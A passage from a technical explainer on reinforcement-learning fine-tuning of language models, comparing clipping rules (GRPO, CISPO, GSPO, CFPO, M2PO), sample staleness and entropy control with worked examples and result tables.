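where clip replaces a ratio outside the range with the nearest limit. At ε = 0.2 the limits are 0.8 and 1.2. The gradient of wA is wA ∇log π. Beyond a limit, the clipped term is a constant, so if the minimum selects it, the token has no gradient.

| Advantage | Ratio | w A | Clipped term | Minimum | Effect on the token |
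|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 | None |
| +1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 | Raises its probability, with weight 0.7 |
| -1 | 1.3 | -1.3 | -1.2 | -1.3 | Lowers its probability, with weight 1.3 |
| -1 | 0.7 | -0.7 | -0.8 | -0.8 | None |

In PPO, a token's gradient is zero once its probability has moved more than 20% in the direction given by the sign of its advantage. If the probability has moved the other way, the gradient stays active and helps to reverse the change. PPO doesn't limit the size of that correction, so a token with an advantage of -1 and a ratio of 10 gets ten times the weight it would have at a ratio of 1.

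Clipping can remove a token's gradient, but it doesn't keep the token's ratio in range. In the two-answer policy, one GRPO step with a learning rate of 1 raised the probability of A from 0.25 to 0.34, a ratio of about 1.36. Clipping could not have prevented this, because every ratio was 1 when the trainer computed that gradient. After that step, A contributes no gradient when its advantage is positive, but its probability can still rise through updates on other tokens, which share the same weights, or through an optimiser that carries over part of its earlier gradients.

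Researchers knew of these limits before the current reasoning recipes existed. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (Çağatan, Akgün and colleagues, 2026) cites two results from 2020. One group showed that clipping fails to bound the KL divergence between successive policies, and Engstrom and colleagues found that implementation details mattered more than clipping. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) still describes the benefits of clipping as poorly understood, although it proves a bound on the number of samples that a simplified, clipped form of PPO needs.

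*Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that clipping the ratio restricts rare tokens too much and common ones too little. A token whose probability rises from 0.01 to 0.013 is outside the clipping range, although only 0.3% of the probability at that position has moved. But a drop from 0.99 to 0.80 is within range, even though it makes the combined probability of all other tokens 20 times as high. The paper proposes limiting an estimate of the divergence between the two policies instead.

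### Clipping tokens, clipping responses and capping weights

GRPO applies PPO's clipping rule to each token, typically with ε = 0.2, so the probability ratio is clipped to between 0.8 and 1.2. DAPO raises only the upper limit, to 1.28 in the original version, mainly to keep the model's samples varied.

*MiniMax-M1*, a 2025 report on a reasoning model, objects that token-level clipping discards the wrong tokens. As *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* explains, words such as "Wait" and "Recheck" are rare, but they can turn a line of reasoning around. If such a word appears in a successful response, the first update may raise its low probability past the limit, and the remaining updates on that batch then ignore it. The method that *MiniMax-M1* (2025) proposes, CISPO (clipped importance-sampling policy optimisation), keeps every token and caps its weight instead:

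L = sg[ min(w, c) ] A log π(token),

where c is the cap and sg means that the trainer treats the bracket as a fixed number when it differentiates. The gradient is min(w, c) A ∇log π, which never vanishes merely because a ratio is large. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the cap as a trade of some bias for less variance.

GSPO goes the other way and clips whole responses. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, define the importance ratio from the likelihood of the whole sequence and apply clipping at that level too. To keep long responses from producing enormous ratios, the method takes the geometric mean of the token ratios:

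s = (w₁ w₂ … w_T)^(1/T),

L = min( s A, clip(s, 1 - ε, 1 + ε) A ).

Suppose a 1,000-token response has a positive advantage, and five of its tokens have a ratio of 2 while the rest have a ratio of 1. GRPO drops the five tokens and trains on the other 995. The geometric mean, s, is only 1.0035, so GSPO keeps all 1,000 tokens if ε = 0.005 and drops them all if ε = 0.0004. Large deviations can also cancel out in the average. If five more tokens had a ratio of 0.5, s would be exactly 1.

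Weighting a response by s has little effect because s stays so close to 1, while the true ratio of the response in the example is 32. Yao and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model using GSPO's clipping, with and without s as a weight, and the learning curves mostly overlapped. This suggests that GSPO's effect comes from discarding responses rather than from correcting for the change in policy.

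CFPO (clipping-free policy optimisation), the method of Çağatan and colleagues, replaces the hard limit with a smooth penalty:

L = w A - |A| (w - 1)² / (2ε).

For an advantage of +1, the slope of L with respect to the ratio w is 1 - (w - 1)/ε. At ε = 0.2, the slope is 1 at w = 1, 0.5 at 1.1, zero at 1.2 and negative beyond that. CFPO therefore pushes a token's ratio back toward the range once it has left it, which PPO does not do. The table shows the weight on ∇log π in the same four cases, with a cap of 5 for CISPO.

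| Advantage | Ratio | GRPO | CISPO | CFPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 1.3 | 0 | 1.3 | -0.65 |
| +1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.75 |
| -1 | 1.3 | -1.3 | -1.3 | -3.25 |
| -1 | 0.7 | 0 | -0.7 | 0.35 |

CISPO and GRPO differ only in the first and last rows, where the policy has already moved in the direction indicated by the advantage. The dispute over clipping is about these two cases.

### Several updates from one batch

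Zheng and colleagues tested what happens without clipping by training a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters on 4,096 mathematics problems. They evaluated it on 90 competition problems, with 32 attempts at each. They sampled 2,048, 4,096 or 8,192 responses at a time and used 1,024 for each update, which gave two, four or eight updates per batch. Their clipping rule drops the same tokens as PPO's, with limits of 0.8 and 1.27. They also capped every importance weight at 5.

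With two or four updates per batch, training collapsed early without clipping. It also collapsed with clipping but without routing replay, which holds the model's choice of sub-networks fixed during the updates. With four or eight updates, clipping and the simpler form of routing replay were not enough, and only a stricter form of replay kept training stable. Stable runs reached about the same peak performance whether they made one update per batch or several. Reusing a batch can therefore speed up training, but there was no sign in these runs that it leads to a better model.

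Making repeated passes over the same responses seems to do more harm than splitting them into smaller batches. Çağatan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on 7,500 mathematics problems and varied the two separately. Splitting each batch into as many as eight parts did not make GRPO collapse, but eight passes over the same batch made it unstable. Eight parts and eight passes both give eight updates per batch, but repeated passes reuse the same advantages, with the same sampling errors. Four passes were safe alone but sometimes led to collapse when the researchers also split the batch.

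CFPO tolerated more reuse than GRPO. GRPO collapsed at eight passes for the base models with 1.5 and 3 billion weights, and at 16 for the 7-billion model. CFPO broke down at 16 passes for the 1.5- and 7-billion models and stayed stable throughout for the 3-billion model. The two methods had similar accuracy on competition-style mathematics, but CFPO did worse on school mathematics with two of the three models, which more often left answers unfinished or switched language after CFPO training.

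In preference training, CFPO's smoother penalty also limited the damage from a learned grader. Starting from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, training with the clipped objective lowered accuracy on a test of exact instruction following from 59.6% to 47.0%, while training with CFPO lowered it to 55.6%. The two methods had similar win rates in an automatic comparison of answers, but the clipped run had learned to write longer answers, and after a correction for length CFPO led by 11.3% to 7.3%. Çağatan and colleagues used the default settings for both methods. CFPO's updates weaken as soon as a ratio moves away from 1, so it changes the policy more slowly at the same learning rate, and a lower learning rate might have given the clipped objective some of the same benefit.

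### Clip thresholds and asynchronous sampling

Khatri and colleagues compared DAPO, GSPO and CISPO on mathematics with an 8-billion-parameter model, as part of a study that used more than 400,000 GPU hours. They fitted a curve to each run's pass rate on held-out problems to estimate its ceiling, the level at which the pass rate would flatten out. GSPO and CISPO had clearly higher ceilings than DAPO, and CISPO was slightly ahead of GSPO late in training.

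The methods also differed in how much the clipping threshold mattered. As DAPO's upper limit increased, the performance ceiling rose and then fell. Most other settings in the study changed how fast a run approached its ceiling, not the ceiling itself. For CISPO, caps of 4, 5 and 8 gave almost the same results. GSPO did poorly with thresholds of a few ten-thousandths, the size its inventors used, but worked well at a few thousandths, where small changes made little difference.

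Several GSPO runs also diverged partway through, with a sudden drop in performance, and the researchers found no bug that could explain it. They could recover the eight-billion-weight model by restarting from an earlier checkpoint, but repeated restarts did not help with Llama-4 Scout, a much larger mixture-of-experts model. They chose CISPO for their final recipe, ScaleRL, partly for this reason.

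However, the loss mattered much less inside the full recipe. When Khatri and colleagues put DAPO's loss back into ScaleRL, the run reached the same ceiling within their margin of error of 0.02, but approached it more slowly. CISPO's early advantage over DAPO therefore depended on the weaker recipe used in that comparison, which lacked ScaleRL's higher-precision calculation of token probabilities, among other things. The main reason to prefer CISPO is then that it needs less tuning.

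They also compared two ways of organising the sampling. In the older one, the samplers generate a large batch with fixed weights, and the trainer splits it into k updates. In the other, PipelineRL, the samplers run continuously. After each update they receive the new weights and use them to continue their unfinished responses, but they keep the calculations stored for the earlier text under the old weights. The trainer pauses if it gets k updates ahead.

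PipelineRL reached a given pass rate with much less computing time, because fewer GPUs stood idle. Its samples also come from a more recent policy on average. The paper describes the two arrangements' ceilings as similar in one place, but elsewhere lists the arrangement among the few choices that shift the ceiling. Limits of four and eight updates worked about equally well, and ScaleRL uses eight.

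With asynchronous sampling, the trainer also needs a policy for the clipping rule to compare the current one with. Some trainers use a snapshot of the policy that they refresh during training, and correct for the older sampling policy with a separate, capped weight. *Let the Batch Decide, On- or Off-Policy* (2026) points out that if the trainer takes the snapshot just before a single update, all the ratios in the clipping rule are 1, so it never clips anything and GRPO has exactly the same gradient as CISPO. The paper reports one such run, with samples at most ten versions old, in which the average reward fell from 0.665 to 0.237 within three steps even though clipping was switched on throughout.

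### Why the experiments disagree

The two largest studies disagree about whether to keep every token's gradient. Khatri and colleagues recommend CISPO, which does, while Zheng and colleagues warn that this can make training unstable. But Zheng and colleagues' runs without clipping were close to CISPO, because they still capped each importance weight at 5, one of the values that worked well in ScaleRL.

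The age of the samples can't explain the difference. The Qwen team made two updates per batch, so its samples were at most one update old, yet training collapsed without clipping. ScaleRL tolerated samples up to eight updates old. The Qwen team's use of a mixture-of-experts model isn't a sufficient explanation either, because ScaleRL also trained one, Llama-4 Scout, with CISPO for 50,000 GPU hours without instability.

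A more likely reason is numerical precision. As a stress test, Zheng and colleagues sampled in 8-bit arithmetic and trained in 16-bit, so the ratios were noisy even before the policy changed. ScaleRL uses 32-bit arithmetic for the last layer in both the sampling and training software. The two recipes also differ in how they average the loss over long responses and in which prompts they keep. The cause is still unknown because neither study varied all of these factors together with clipping.

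A third comparison favours clipping and also disagrees with ScaleRL about GSPO. In *ARLArena*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tuned each method separately, then trained a four-billion-weight model on household tasks in a text world, online shopping, a box-pushing puzzle and mathematics with tools. The average scores were 52.3 for GSPO, 46.2 for GRPO and 34.0 for CISPO. On the household tasks, CISPO improved faster than GRPO at first but collapsed around step 130. Its gradients exploded, and the model stopped writing actions in a valid format.

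Wang, Zhang and colleagues traced the collapse of a similar method, SAPO, to tokens with negative advantages and low ratios (the last row of the table of four cases). These tokens multiplied as the run broke down. Removing whole responses of this kind from CISPO's updates raised its success rate on the household tasks from 54.4% to 78.9%, about the same as GSPO's 78.6%. Because they changed only which responses the updates used, this is good evidence that the stale negative updates caused the collapse and were not just a symptom of it. Other remedies were less consistent. A stronger KL penalty helped SAPO but hurt CISPO.

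Negative updates are more dangerous than positive ones because they don't shrink by themselves. In the two-answer policy, the score of A is 1 - p, where p is A's probability. The score falls to zero as a rewarded answer approaches a probability of 1, which stops the update, but it grows towards 1 as a penalised answer approaches a probability of zero. Only the importance ratio that multiplies the score can then shrink the update. PPO stops the update once the ratio drops below 0.8, while in CISPO with no lower limit on the weight, the update only shrinks in proportion to the ratio.

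If the loss omits the ratio, the push does not decline at all. *ASymPO* (2026) tested two such losses in asynchronous training, and both collapsed in all three model families. Two other losses without the ratio stayed stable because they keep the positive and negative updates in balance. In *BAPO*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) likewise find that samples with negative advantages dominate off-policy updates, and they adjust the clipping limits during training to restore the balance.

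This may also explain part of the disagreement about CISPO, because researchers use the name for different rules. The version in *ARLArena* has a lower limit on the weight, 1 - ε_low, so a token whose probability has fallen close to zero can still get a substantial negative push. ScaleRL and *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), a report on later models from the company that introduced CISPO, set the lower limit to zero, which lets the weight shrink with the ratio. However, the Qwen team's runs without clipping also had no lower limit, and they still collapsed.

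The GSPO results may conflict because the sequences differed in length. Wang, Zhang and colleagues clipped each turn of an episode separately, while ScaleRL clipped reasoning traces of up to 14,000 tokens, where large deviations can average out more easily. ScaleRL also used a threshold about ten times as wide as the original, which lets through responses that the original would have dropped. Khatri and colleagues don't report whether the divergence depended on the threshold.

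### Samples hundreds of updates old

Runs on very old data make the disagreement easier to interpret. Zheng, Zhao and Chen trained models only on responses generated at least 256 updates earlier, and used each response once. For the first 256 updates, they used responses from the original model. With ordinary clipping, GRPO learned more slowly and ended up less accurate than with fresh samples. Without clipping, it did much better at first than with clipping, sometimes as well as with fresh samples, and then collapsed.

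Old samples therefore still contain most of what the model needs to learn, and clipping protects the run but discards some of that information. A method that keeps every token's gradient will do better in an early comparison but can do worse in a longer one. CISPO fits this pattern in the agent tasks, where it started fast and later collapsed, but not in ScaleRL, where it stayed stable through a long run. When Zheng, Zhao and Chen tried CISPO at this level of staleness, it broke down early. GSPO stayed stable but lost accuracy, much as GRPO did.

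Few tokens account for the difference. In the largest model, which has 32 billion weights, clipping removed 1.22% of tokens when the samples were old and 0.05% when they were fresh. Among 90 million training tokens from a smaller model, those with ratios further from 1 came from positions with higher entropy, where probability was spread more evenly over the possible next tokens. The words that GRPO clipped most often included "First", "Thus" and "verify", which begin or connect steps of an argument. This supports the objection that led to CISPO, but keeping such tokens is also risky because their probabilities change the most.

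The low share of clipped tokens also shows that the number of updates is a poor measure of staleness. Nearly 99% of tokens were not clipped even after 256 updates, but 256 larger updates could have made the samples useless.

Zheng, Zhao and Chen propose limiting the average change over a batch instead of the change in each token. Their method, M2PO, calculates the average of (log w)² over the tokens that PPO could clip, which are those whose ratios have moved in the direction of their advantage. If the average exceeds 0.04, M2PO removes the tokens with the largest values until the average is back under the limit. It therefore keeps tokens with large changes as long as they are rare. Suppose 15 of 1,000 such tokens have a ratio of 5 and the rest have a ratio of 1. The average is 0.039, so M2PO keeps them all, while GRPO would drop all 15. If 30 tokens had a ratio of 5, M2PO would remove 15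 of them.

The table shows average accuracy on eight mathematics benchmarks. The "fresh" samples are up to three updates old, because each batch gave four updates.

| Model | GRPO, fresh | GRPO, 256 updates old | GSPO, 256 updates old | M2PO, 256 updates old |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 25.2% | 22.5% | 22.6% | 25.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.3% | 45.7% | 44.7% | 48.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 33.0% | 30.4% | 30.1% | 36.6% |
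| Qwen3-4B-Base | 50.7% | 40.1% | 43.2% | 51.3% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 53.6% | 46.7% | not tested | 55.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 51.6% | 47.0% | not tested | 52.6% |

M2PO on old samples matched or beat GRPO on fresh ones for every model except Qwen2.5-Math-7B, where it came within half a point. This comparison changes both the method and the data, so it doesn't show that old samples are better. The researchers also picked each run's best checkpoint using the same benchmarks they reported, which inflates the scores of runs whose accuracy fluctuates. But M2PO beat GRPO on equally old samples by up to 11.2 points, and the gap is too large and too consistent to come from checkpoint selection alone. M2PO's threshold didn't need retuning between models, though a much higher one led to collapse.

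Staleness also varies within an asynchronous batch, which mixes recent and older text. *Stale but Stable* (2026) argues that one fixed clipping range is either too tight for most tokens or too loose for the most outdated ones. Its method keeps the ordinary range for most tokens and narrows it for those whose ratios have moved unusually far from 1. It does not restrict updates that move a token's ratio back toward 1.

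None of these rules corrects the advantage, which can also go out of date. A rollout's reward depends on how the old policy finished it. If the old policy made a good first step and then usually failed, the step gets a negative advantage, even if the current policy would now succeed from there. *COPC* treats this as a separate source of error and corrects the advantages as well as the token weights, using a value model. It still outperformed the other asynchronous methods with samples 64 updates old, and in the search tasks it stayed stable while most of the others collapsed late in training.

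## Keeping samples varied through a long run

A run can stall because the model's samples gradually become too alike, even when no single update is harmful. Nearly identical rollouts usually get equal rewards, which give GRPO no learning signal. Trainers track the policy's average entropy to detect this.

In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tracked entropy in 11 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights as they trained them on mathematics and code, without a KL penalty or any reward for entropy. Entropy dropped sharply at the start of every run and kept falling towards zero. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in validation scores came in the first 200 of 2,400 updates. Researchers call this fall entropy collapse, although reward and capability need not fall with it.

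### Why entropy usually falls

Suppose a policy gives token A a probability of 0.8 and token B a probability of 0.2. Its entropy, using natural logarithms, is 0.50 nats. If A is correct and training raises its probability to 0.85, entropy falls to 0.42. If B is correct and training raises its probability to 0.25, entropy rises to 0.56. Rewarding a likely token therefore lowers entropy, while rewarding an unlikely one raises it. Penalties do the opposite, so penalising an unlikely token also lowers entropy.

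For any number of tokens, Petrenko and colleagues derive the first-order change in entropy from one policy-gradient step. If the policy has a separate logit (the number that the softmax turns into a probability) for each token v, the change is

ΔH ≈ -η Σ π(v)² A(v) (log π(v) + H),

where η is the learning rate and A(v) is the token's average reward minus the policy's average reward. Because H is the average of -log π, the last factor is positive for tokens that are more probable than is typical at that position. Entropy therefore falls when probable tokens tend to have high advantages. In the example, if A earns 1 and B earns 0, the advantages are 0.2 and -0.8, and entropy changes by -0.071η. If B is the correct token, it changes by +0.071η.

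Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, show that raising a token's logit lowers entropy if the token's probability is above e⁻ᴴ, where H is the current entropy, and raises entropy if it is below. At an entropy of 0.50, this threshold is 0.61. The most likely token can never be below the threshold, because H is an average of -log π and cannot be less than the smallest value in that average. Reinforcing that token therefore never makes the model's next samples more varied, at least to first order. To test the rule, they trained only on rewarded tokens above the threshold, and entropy fell. It rose when they trained only on rewarded tokens below the threshold. With penalised tokens, both results were reversed.

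A pretrained model is usually right more often when it is confident, so its more probable tokens tend to have higher advantages, and training lowers entropy on average. If advantages were uncorrelated with token probabilities, the rises and falls in entropy would cancel on average. Cui and colleagues found that the covariance that drives entropy down stayed mostly positive throughout training, although it shrank over time.

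Reusing samples speeds up changes in entropy, whether it is falling or rising. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with one, two or four updates per batch. Extra updates made entropy fall faster with ordinary clipping and rise faster with a looser upper clipping limit, which itself made entropy rise. Training on less varied prompts also generally lowered entropy.

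The starting model can also affect which training method loses entropy faster. Petrenko and colleagues trained models on AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent completes everyday tasks by writing code that operates simulated apps. GRPO reduced the entropy of Qwen3 models faster than strictly on-policy training did, but with Qwen2.5-32B, entropy collapsed in the on-policy runs instead.

### Giving rare tokens more room

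*DAPO* (2025), a report by ByteDance and Tsinghua University, argues that PPO's upper clipping limit contributes to the collapse in entropy. With ε = 0.2, a rewarded token sampled with probability 0.01 reaches the limit when its probability rises to 0.012. For a token sampled with probability 0.9, the limit is 1.08, which no probability can reach, so clipping never stops its rise. The upper limit therefore mostly removes updates that would have raised entropy. In DAPO's runs, the tokens that hit this limit had an average probability below 0.2.

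DAPO's higher limit of 1.28 lets the rare token reach 0.0128 instead. The difference compounds because the limit applies again to each batch. A token that rose exactly to its limit in ten successive batches would become about 12 times as likely, instead of 6 times.

The lower limit has the opposite effect on entropy. It mostly stops the trainer from making rare, penalised tokens even less likely, which would sharpen the policy. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that removing only the upper limit raised entropy, while removing only the lower one reduced it. Jin and colleagues likewise found that loosening only the lower limit, to 0.72, caused the worst collapse of any setting they tried, while tightening it to 0.88 preserved some entropy. When they removed both limits, the policy kept more entropy than with ordinary clipping,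 and training did not become unstable when they made few updates per batch.

DAPO's change improves accuracy modestly. It was one of five changes, added in sequence, that together raised Qwen2.5-32B's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, from 30% to 50%. Raising the upper limit took the score from 36% to 38%, though the gain might have been different had the changes been added in another order. On a broader set of benchmarks, the higher limit raised the same model's average score from 45.8 to 47.2, according to *Recipe*, a documentation page for the widely used training library verl.

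A uniformly higher limit also lets common tokens keep gaining probability. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR from a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) therefore makes the limits depend on a token's current probability, with more room for rare tokens and less for common ones. This rule raises entropy when applied to the upper limit and reduces it when applied to the lower one. Switching between the two can make entropy rise in the first half of a run and fall in the second.

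### How far one batch can move entropy

Petrenko and colleagues also prove a limit on the change. If every token's importance ratio at some position lies between 1 - ε_low and 1 + ε_high, then

(1 - ε_low) H_old ≤ H_new ≤ (1 + ε_high) H_old.

The new policy's entropy is at most the average of -log π_old over the new policy's tokens, because the gap between them is a KL divergence, which is never negative. Each token's probability under the new policy is at most 1 + ε_high times its probability under the old policy, so this average is at most (1 + ε_high) H_old, which gives the upper bound. The same argument with the two policies swapped gives the lower bound.

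Clipping does not guarantee the condition, because it removes a token's gradient without holding its ratio in range. It also applies only to the sampled token, while the condition covers the whole vocabulary. Suppose the policy samples A, and A's probability rises from 0.8 to 0.9. A's ratio is 1.125, which is too small to clip, but B has fallen from 0.2 to 0.1, a ratio of 0.5. Entropy drops from 0.50 to 0.33, a loss of 35% where the bound would have allowed 20%. Even when the condition holds, losing 20% of the entropy per batch leaves 11% of the original after ten batches.

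### How rounding biases the limits

The number format used in training can undo some of DAPO's asymmetry. Common training software rounds the model's outputs to bfloat16, a 16-bit format with only two or three significant digits. The trainer then computes each importance ratio by subtracting the old log-probability from the new one and exponentiating the difference, which contains rounding error from both. An error of +0.03 in the difference multiplies the ratio by 1.0305, and an error of -0.03 multiplies it by 0.9704. These factors average slightly more than 1, so symmetrical errors make the ratio too high on average. Rewarded tokens then reach the upper limit too early and penalised tokens reach the lower limit too late, as Petrenko and colleagues point out, and both effects reduce entropy.

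This average bias is tiny, about one part in 12,000 for tokens with probabilities between 0.0003 and 0.018. The gaps between rounded values can matter more. In that range, bfloat16 log-probabilities are 1/32 apart, so near the upper clipping limit of 1.28 the computed ratio can only be 1.245 or 1.284. Near the lower limit of 0.8, it can only be 0.804 or 0.779. Clipping therefore takes effect at true ratios of about 1.26 and 0.79 on average. For these rare tokens, both limits have moved in the direction that lowers entropy.

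In Petrenko and colleagues' DAPO runs, rounding changed whether clipping applied for fewer than 0.1% of tokens. When they kept the outputs in full precision and trained in float16, which has three more bits of precision than bfloat16, entropy on AppWorld rose rapidly instead of collapsing. In support of their explanation, full-precision outputs made no measurable difference to strictly on-policy training, which doesn't need clipping. However, float16 also makes gradients more accurate, so the combined result doesn't show how much the clipping bias contributed. It does suggest that some collapses in earlier papers came from the number format rather than the algorithm.

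### Does entropy predict performance?

Cui and colleagues found that a simple curve linked validation accuracy R to entropy in all their runs:

R = -a exp(H) + b.

The constants a and b depend on the model and the data, and these two constants were enough to fit more than 200 measurements. With illustrative values of a = 0.2 and b = 0.7, accuracy rises from 34% at an entropy of 0.6 to 48% at 0.1, and it cannot exceed 50%, its value at zero entropy. The researchers conclude that training raises accuracy by using up entropy, and that accuracy stops improving when no entropy is left.

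A good fit within a run is weak evidence of cause, though. Accuracy rises and entropy falls during training, both quickly at first and then slowly, so a smooth curve could connect them even if neither affected the other. The law also covers only runs without entropy control, and accuracy can rise without a fall in entropy. When Jin and colleagues held entropy near its starting value, accuracy on the 2024 AIME kept improving and passed that of the ordinary run, whose entropy had collapsed.

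Jin and colleagues also calculated the rank correlation between entropy and average accuracy during training. It was close to zero on four of five mathematics benchmarks, between -0.15 and 0.09. It was -0.89 on a coding benchmark and 0.63 on instruction following, although they trained only on mathematics. Entropy was more closely related to pass@64, with correlations of 0.13 to 0.59 on all five mathematics benchmarks. This makes sense because varied samples help most when only one attempt has to succeed. It doesn't settle the dispute over whether training expands what a model can solve.

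Runs with the same entropy can also perform differently. In the ScaleRL study, Khatri and colleagues compared runs with different batch sizes. Entropy changed in almost the same way in both, but the run with larger batches scored clearly higher.

Petrenko and colleagues argue that entropy throughout training matters more than its final value. They added up the entropy in each run until a given checkpoint and found that the total correlated with test accuracy. The correlation was stronger on AppWorld than on competition mathematics, where they suspect that Qwen3's developers had already optimised the models heavily. But the total can only grow during training, and accuracy usually rises too, so some of the correlation may just reflect how long each model had trained.

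Their experiment with two successive tasks is more persuasive. They trained Qwen3-8B on either AppWorld or competition mathematics, then took the best checkpoint and trained it on the other task. Models first trained with GRPO had lost most of their entropy and learned the second task poorly. Models first trained with DAPO or a method with explicit entropy control learned it much better. This pattern held for both task orders, averaged over three runs. Low entropy may therefore make a model hard to train further even when it does little harm to current scores.

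Average entropy is also ambiguous because it mixes different kinds of uncertainty. Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, separate successful responses from failed ones:

H = p H_success + (1 - p) H_fail,

where p is the success rate and each H is the average token entropy of that kind of response. If successful responses have an entropy of 0.3 and failed ones 0.6, raising the success rate from 40% to 80% lowers the average from 0.48 to 0.36. The model has only made fewer mistakes, and its correct answers are as varied as before.

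One study compared six training objectives on Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion weights. At the end of all 12 runs, failed responses had higher entropy than successful ones, although in two runs the difference was within the margin of error when responses to the same questions were compared. The ranking by entropy didn't match the ranking by accuracy. One method, GTPO, drove entropy close to zero early in training, and its models still solved 61% and 71% of a set of mathematics problems. However, the trained models that could be assessed all used somewhat fewer distinct correct strategies than the original. Each configuration was run only once, so small differences in the ranking mean little, but the GTPO result is hard to reconcile with treating low entropy alone as a sign of failure.

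Verma reports some runs in which low entropy accompanied useful sharpening, and another in which entropy stayed high while accuracy zigzagged. Entropy is therefore most useful as a warning that a trainer checks against validation scores and pass@k.

### When entropy rises instead

Too much entropy also damages a run. When the policy spreads probability over many unlikely tokens, more of its samples contain errors, repetition or text unrelated to the task. If few samples earn a reward, the updates can do little to correct the policy.

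The difficulty of a run's problems partly determines whether entropy tends to collapse or explode. Cheng, Xie and colleagues tested an entropy bonus (an extra reward for entropy) and a KL penalty on sets of easy and hard problems, using 256 prompts per update and 16 rollouts per prompt. On easy problems, too little regularisation often let entropy collapse early, and using both terms gave the highest reward. On hard problems, removing both terms worked best. The bonus alone could make entropy and response length explode, although adding the KL penalty could delay this. Training on a mix of easy and hard problems was also most stable without either term.

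The rule for single tokens suggests why hard problems are more vulnerable. When the model solves one, its response probably contains some unlikely tokens, and rewarding those raises entropy. In most other groups on hard problems, every response fails, so there is no policy gradient, but an entropy bonus still acts on every token, opposed only by the KL penalty.

An agent's entropy can rise sharply more than once during training. Li, Im and Li (2026), in *Cyclical Entropy Eruption*, trained agents on household tasks in a text world and on simulated online shopping. At first, entropy fell as the models learned to write their actions in a valid format. It then rose sharply and subsided in cycles that continued through training. During the rises, reward often stalled or fell. The models also repeated sentences more often and selected product attributes that were not on the page.

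The proposed explanation is that the model represents successful and failed episodes similarly, because both follow the same format and contain many of the same actions. Their gradients therefore point in similar directions, so lowering the probability of a failed episode also lowers the probability of successful ones.

For example, let g₁ and g₂ be the gradients of the log-probabilities of a successful and a failed episode, with advantages of +1 and -1. The first-order change in the successful episode's log-probability is η(g₁·g₁ - g₂·g₁), where η is the learning rate. If g₁ has length 1, g₂ has length 2, and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.8, this is η(1 - 1.6) = -0.6η. The successful episode becomes less likely despite its positive advantage. Valid episodes were the most likely ones before the update, so making them less likely flattens the policy. The flatter policy produces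 more varied episodes, which interfere less with each other. Successful episodes then become more likely again, the samples become more alike, and the cycle repeats.

The measurements fit this account. Gradients from penalised episodes overlapped more with the rest of the group just before an eruption than after it, and the log-probability of valid episodes fell during training. Li and colleagues then added a loss that separates the model's internal representations of successful and failed episodes. The loss raised the success of Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO by 2.8 points on the household tasks and 3.1 points on shopping. With the loss added, a Llama model whose GRPO run had collapsed to 0% reached 79.7%. These gains support the explanation but don't confirm each step, since clearer representations could help an agent in other ways.

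### Ways to control entropy

The oldest method is to add an entropy bonus, βH, to the objective. For a single token, the best policy is then proportional to exp(R/β), so it can change abruptly with β. Suppose one token out of 100,000 earns a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0. At β = 0.05, the best policy chooses the rewarded token 99.98% of the time. At β = 0.1, it does so only 18% of the time and spreads the remaining probability evenly over the other 99,999 tokens. This example is extreme because it ignores what the model learned in pretraining, but it shows how a moderate change in β can make a harmless bonus harmful. *Scaling Up RL* calls tuning a fixed coefficient notoriously brittle.

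An adaptive controller changes the coefficient of the entropy bonus during the run. Jin and colleagues used a version that applies the bonus only while entropy is below a target. The coefficient grows by a fixed amount after each update below the target and shrinks by the same amount after each update above it. In their run, entropy first fell sharply, then recovered and fluctuated around the target. The controller can stop applying the bonus, but it can't push entropy down when something else is raising it. It also requires choosing a target instead of a coefficient, and the target needs careful calibration too.

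Petrenko and colleagues change the advantages instead. Their method, REPO (regulated entropy policy optimisation), uses

A_REPO = A - β (log π - average log π).

A rare token has a log-probability below the average, so its advantage goes up, and a common token's advantage goes down. In expectation this is the same as an entropy bonus with coefficient β. But REPO uses much less memory than an exact bonus, because it needs only the probability of the sampled token at each position, not of every token in the vocabulary.

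The variant they tested most, REPO-R, scales the correction with the size of the advantage and leaves out the average:

A_REPO-R = A - ζ |A| log π.

With ζ = 0.05, the advantage of a correct token rises from 1 to 1.23 if its probability is 0.01, and to 1.005 if its probability is 0.9. Incorrect tokens with the same probabilities get advantages of -0.77 and -0.995, so the trainer penalises rare mistakes less. The controller doubles ζ when entropy is below its starting level and halves it when entropy is above. It can also make ζ negative, which lowers entropy.

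Their other method, ADAPO (adaptive DAPO), controls entropy through clipping. It starts with ε_high at 0.28, which gives DAPO's upper limit of 1.28. ADAPO raises ε_high by 5%, up to 0.32, when entropy is below its starting level, and lowers it by 5%, down to 0.2, when entropy is above that level. The table gives the results for Qwen3-32B, averaged over three runs. RLOO is the strictly on-policy method, with a leave-one-out baseline. The entropy changes compare each run's best checkpoint with the original model.

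| Method | AppWorld, normal tasks | AppWorld, hard tasks | Entropy change, AppWorld | AIME 2024 | Entropy change, AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 77% | 61% | -36% | 53% | +28% |
| GRPO | 67% | 46% | -57% | 51% | +40% |
| GRPO with adaptive entropy bonus | 71% | 49% | +27% | not reported | not reported |
| REPO-R | 73% | 54% | +7% | 49% | +117% |
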